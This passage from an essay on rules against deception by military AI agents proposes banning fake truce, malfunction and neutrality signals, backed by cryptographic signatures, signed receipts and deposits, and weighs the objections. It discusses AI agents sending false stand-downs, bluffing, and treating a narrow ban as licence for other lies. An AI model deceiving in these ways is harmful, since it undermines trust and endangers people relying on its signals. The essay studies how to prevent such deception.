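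The idea only partly applies to rival agents. A developer can filter its phrase out of everything outsiders send to its model, but nobody controls all the messages on a battlefield, so an enemy could copy the phrase as easily as a white flag. Rival agents would need a cryptographic signature instead. Finnveden knew of no way for a language model to check one without outside software, which an intruder might tamper with.

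The testing exception raises a harder problem, because Finnveden expects a developer to choose, for each model, between testing it on every kind of lie and being able to communicate credibly with it. A military agent needs both, since enemies will send it false truces and it must still recognise a real one. An army that trained its agent on thousands of false truces and hardly any real ones might teach it to refuse every truce. The training examples should therefore include many genuine signals, and the false ones should differ from them in ways the agent could detect in practice, such as a bad signature or launchers that keep moving.

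### Identity, records and punishment

Proposals for tracing agents are more developed than the evidence that tracing changes how agents behave. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, call for shared systems that would link an agent's actions to a person or company and help others detect and repair harm. Such systems would supply the owner's reputation that the calculation above depends on. States at war are unlikely to reveal which agent belongs to which unit, but a signature could show that a stand-down message came from an authorised part of a state's forces without revealing which part.

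The draft requirements for digital emblems by Fainchtein and colleagues distinguish three levels of proof. The weakest shows that a valid emblem was available at the time, the next that the other party obtained it, and the strongest that the other party also checked it. The two stronger levels are ruled out for hospitals because their emblems are checked in secret, but an agent that announces a truce needs proof that its rival received the message. The rival could return a signed receipt with the time and result of its check, much as the draft suggests for customs officers who inspect the emblem on a diplomatic pouch. If shooting started afterwards, both sides would have evidence of what was promised and when.

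Agents would still have to punish the cheating that records reveal. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models would give up points of their own to enforce cooperation. The models could join a group whose members could use their points to reward or punish one another, or a group without sanctions. Some models built up and kept a high level of cooperation. Others drifted in and out of it or let it decline, and OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before answering, did badly. Those models are now old, so how they ranked matters less than how widely their results varied. Agents that have the means to punish cheating will not necessarily use them well.

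Reputation has mixed results too. The agents in Shi and colleagues' dinner game came to trust one another without cooperating, so a general record of honesty may be a poor guide to whether an agent will attack. For this rule, the relevant record is how often an agent's stand-downs, alerts and claims of neutrality turned out to be true.

Agents should not decide on punishments alone. They could briefly stop accepting a suspect's signals automatically while officers on both sides compare records. A neutral state might hold a deposit that a proven cheat would forfeit. If losing the deposit were the only penalty and a cheat had a 25% chance of being caught, the deposit would have to exceed 40 to deter a gain of 10.

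### Why not require honesty about everything?

A general duty of honesty would be simpler to state than a list of banned deceptions, and agents could not search it for gaps. It suits agents that book flights or negotiate contracts for people who are not enemies. But in war it would ban ordinary ruses, so armies would ignore it. Agents would then learn that their rivals routinely break the rule, and they would have no more reason to trust a stand-down message sent under it than any other message.

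A general duty would also be harder to enforce because it would cover more messages. Suppose that agents exchange 1,000 messages a day, five of which are listed signals, and that investigators can check 50. They could examine all five closely under the narrow rule, but a random check under the general duty would cover only 5% of the messages, far below the 53% in the example. The investigators could concentrate on the most dangerous lies, but they would then be working from a list, as they would under the narrow rule.

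A drawback of the narrow rule is that agents must be good at lying about some things and reliable about others, and must tell the two apart under pressure. Engineers can reduce the risk of an agent sending a listed signal falsely by taking away its direct control of those signals. A separate program could hold the signing key and would not sign a stand-down while the agent's weapons were still carrying out an attack. The agent could still bluff freely in ordinary messages.

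### Objections

Rivals may refuse to agree to a rule. Only 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed a non-binding declaration on military AI, and the United States and China were not among them, according to Digital Pakistan's *US and China reject AI warfare rules at summit*. But a promise not to fake signals is useful even if only one side makes it. That side gives up the chance to cheat, but its signals become more believable, and it does not have to trust anyone. Similarly, experts in a war game that CNAS ran with the Hoover Institution thought the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for drones even if China refused or cheated, Breaking Defense reports. Their judgement was about avoiding accidents, however, and may not hold for deliberate deception during a war.

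Agreements can also do harm when they fail. Shugart notes that violating one commitment can undermine the others, and that in a crisis a state may treat the violation as a reason to escalate. These risks are a reason to keep the list of commitments very short and to continue holding review meetings after a breach, as the two navies did in 1980.

A second objection is that nobody can observe intent. The notice period avoids this problem for truces, but not for malfunction alerts, where the question is whether the fault was real. A rival also cannot easily tell whether a false signal came from the operators, a software error or an agent that discovered the trick for itself. The rule could require the owner to correct any false signal promptly, whatever caused it. Failure to do so would be a breach, but only proof of a plan would justify the heaviest penalty. A government could still pass off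 its first deception as an accident, but would find it harder to do so again.

The list might also invite abuse, because cheats could learn from it which signals make a rival hold fire. This is the compliance paradox again, and the best answer is to limit what a sender can obtain with each signal. An agent that receives a stand-down signal could stop shooting but keep its sensors on, move people under cover and refuse to let vehicles come closer. If such precautions cut the gain from a fake from 10 to 3, the required detection rate falls from 53% to about 16%. If they also reduced the value of an honest signal from 1 to 0.8, the required rate would still be only about 20%. Some signals cannot be limited in this way, such as surrender, because a surrendering soldier needs the enemy to stop shooting altogether.

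Finally, a ban on a few lies may seem to permit all the others. Forethought worries that a company's employees might read its policy as "a license to do whatever they want within their boundaries", so the draft also states a wider aim of cooperation. Lawyers can add a similar sentence to a treaty, but it is less clear that this would restrain an AI agent that its developers have rewarded for winning.

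Researchers could measure this effect by having three groups of agents play the same conflict game, one with the short list, one with a general duty of honesty and one with no rule. If the group with the list told more unlisted lies than the group with no rule, the list would be acting as a licence. The designers would then have to weigh those extra lies against any fall in false truces.
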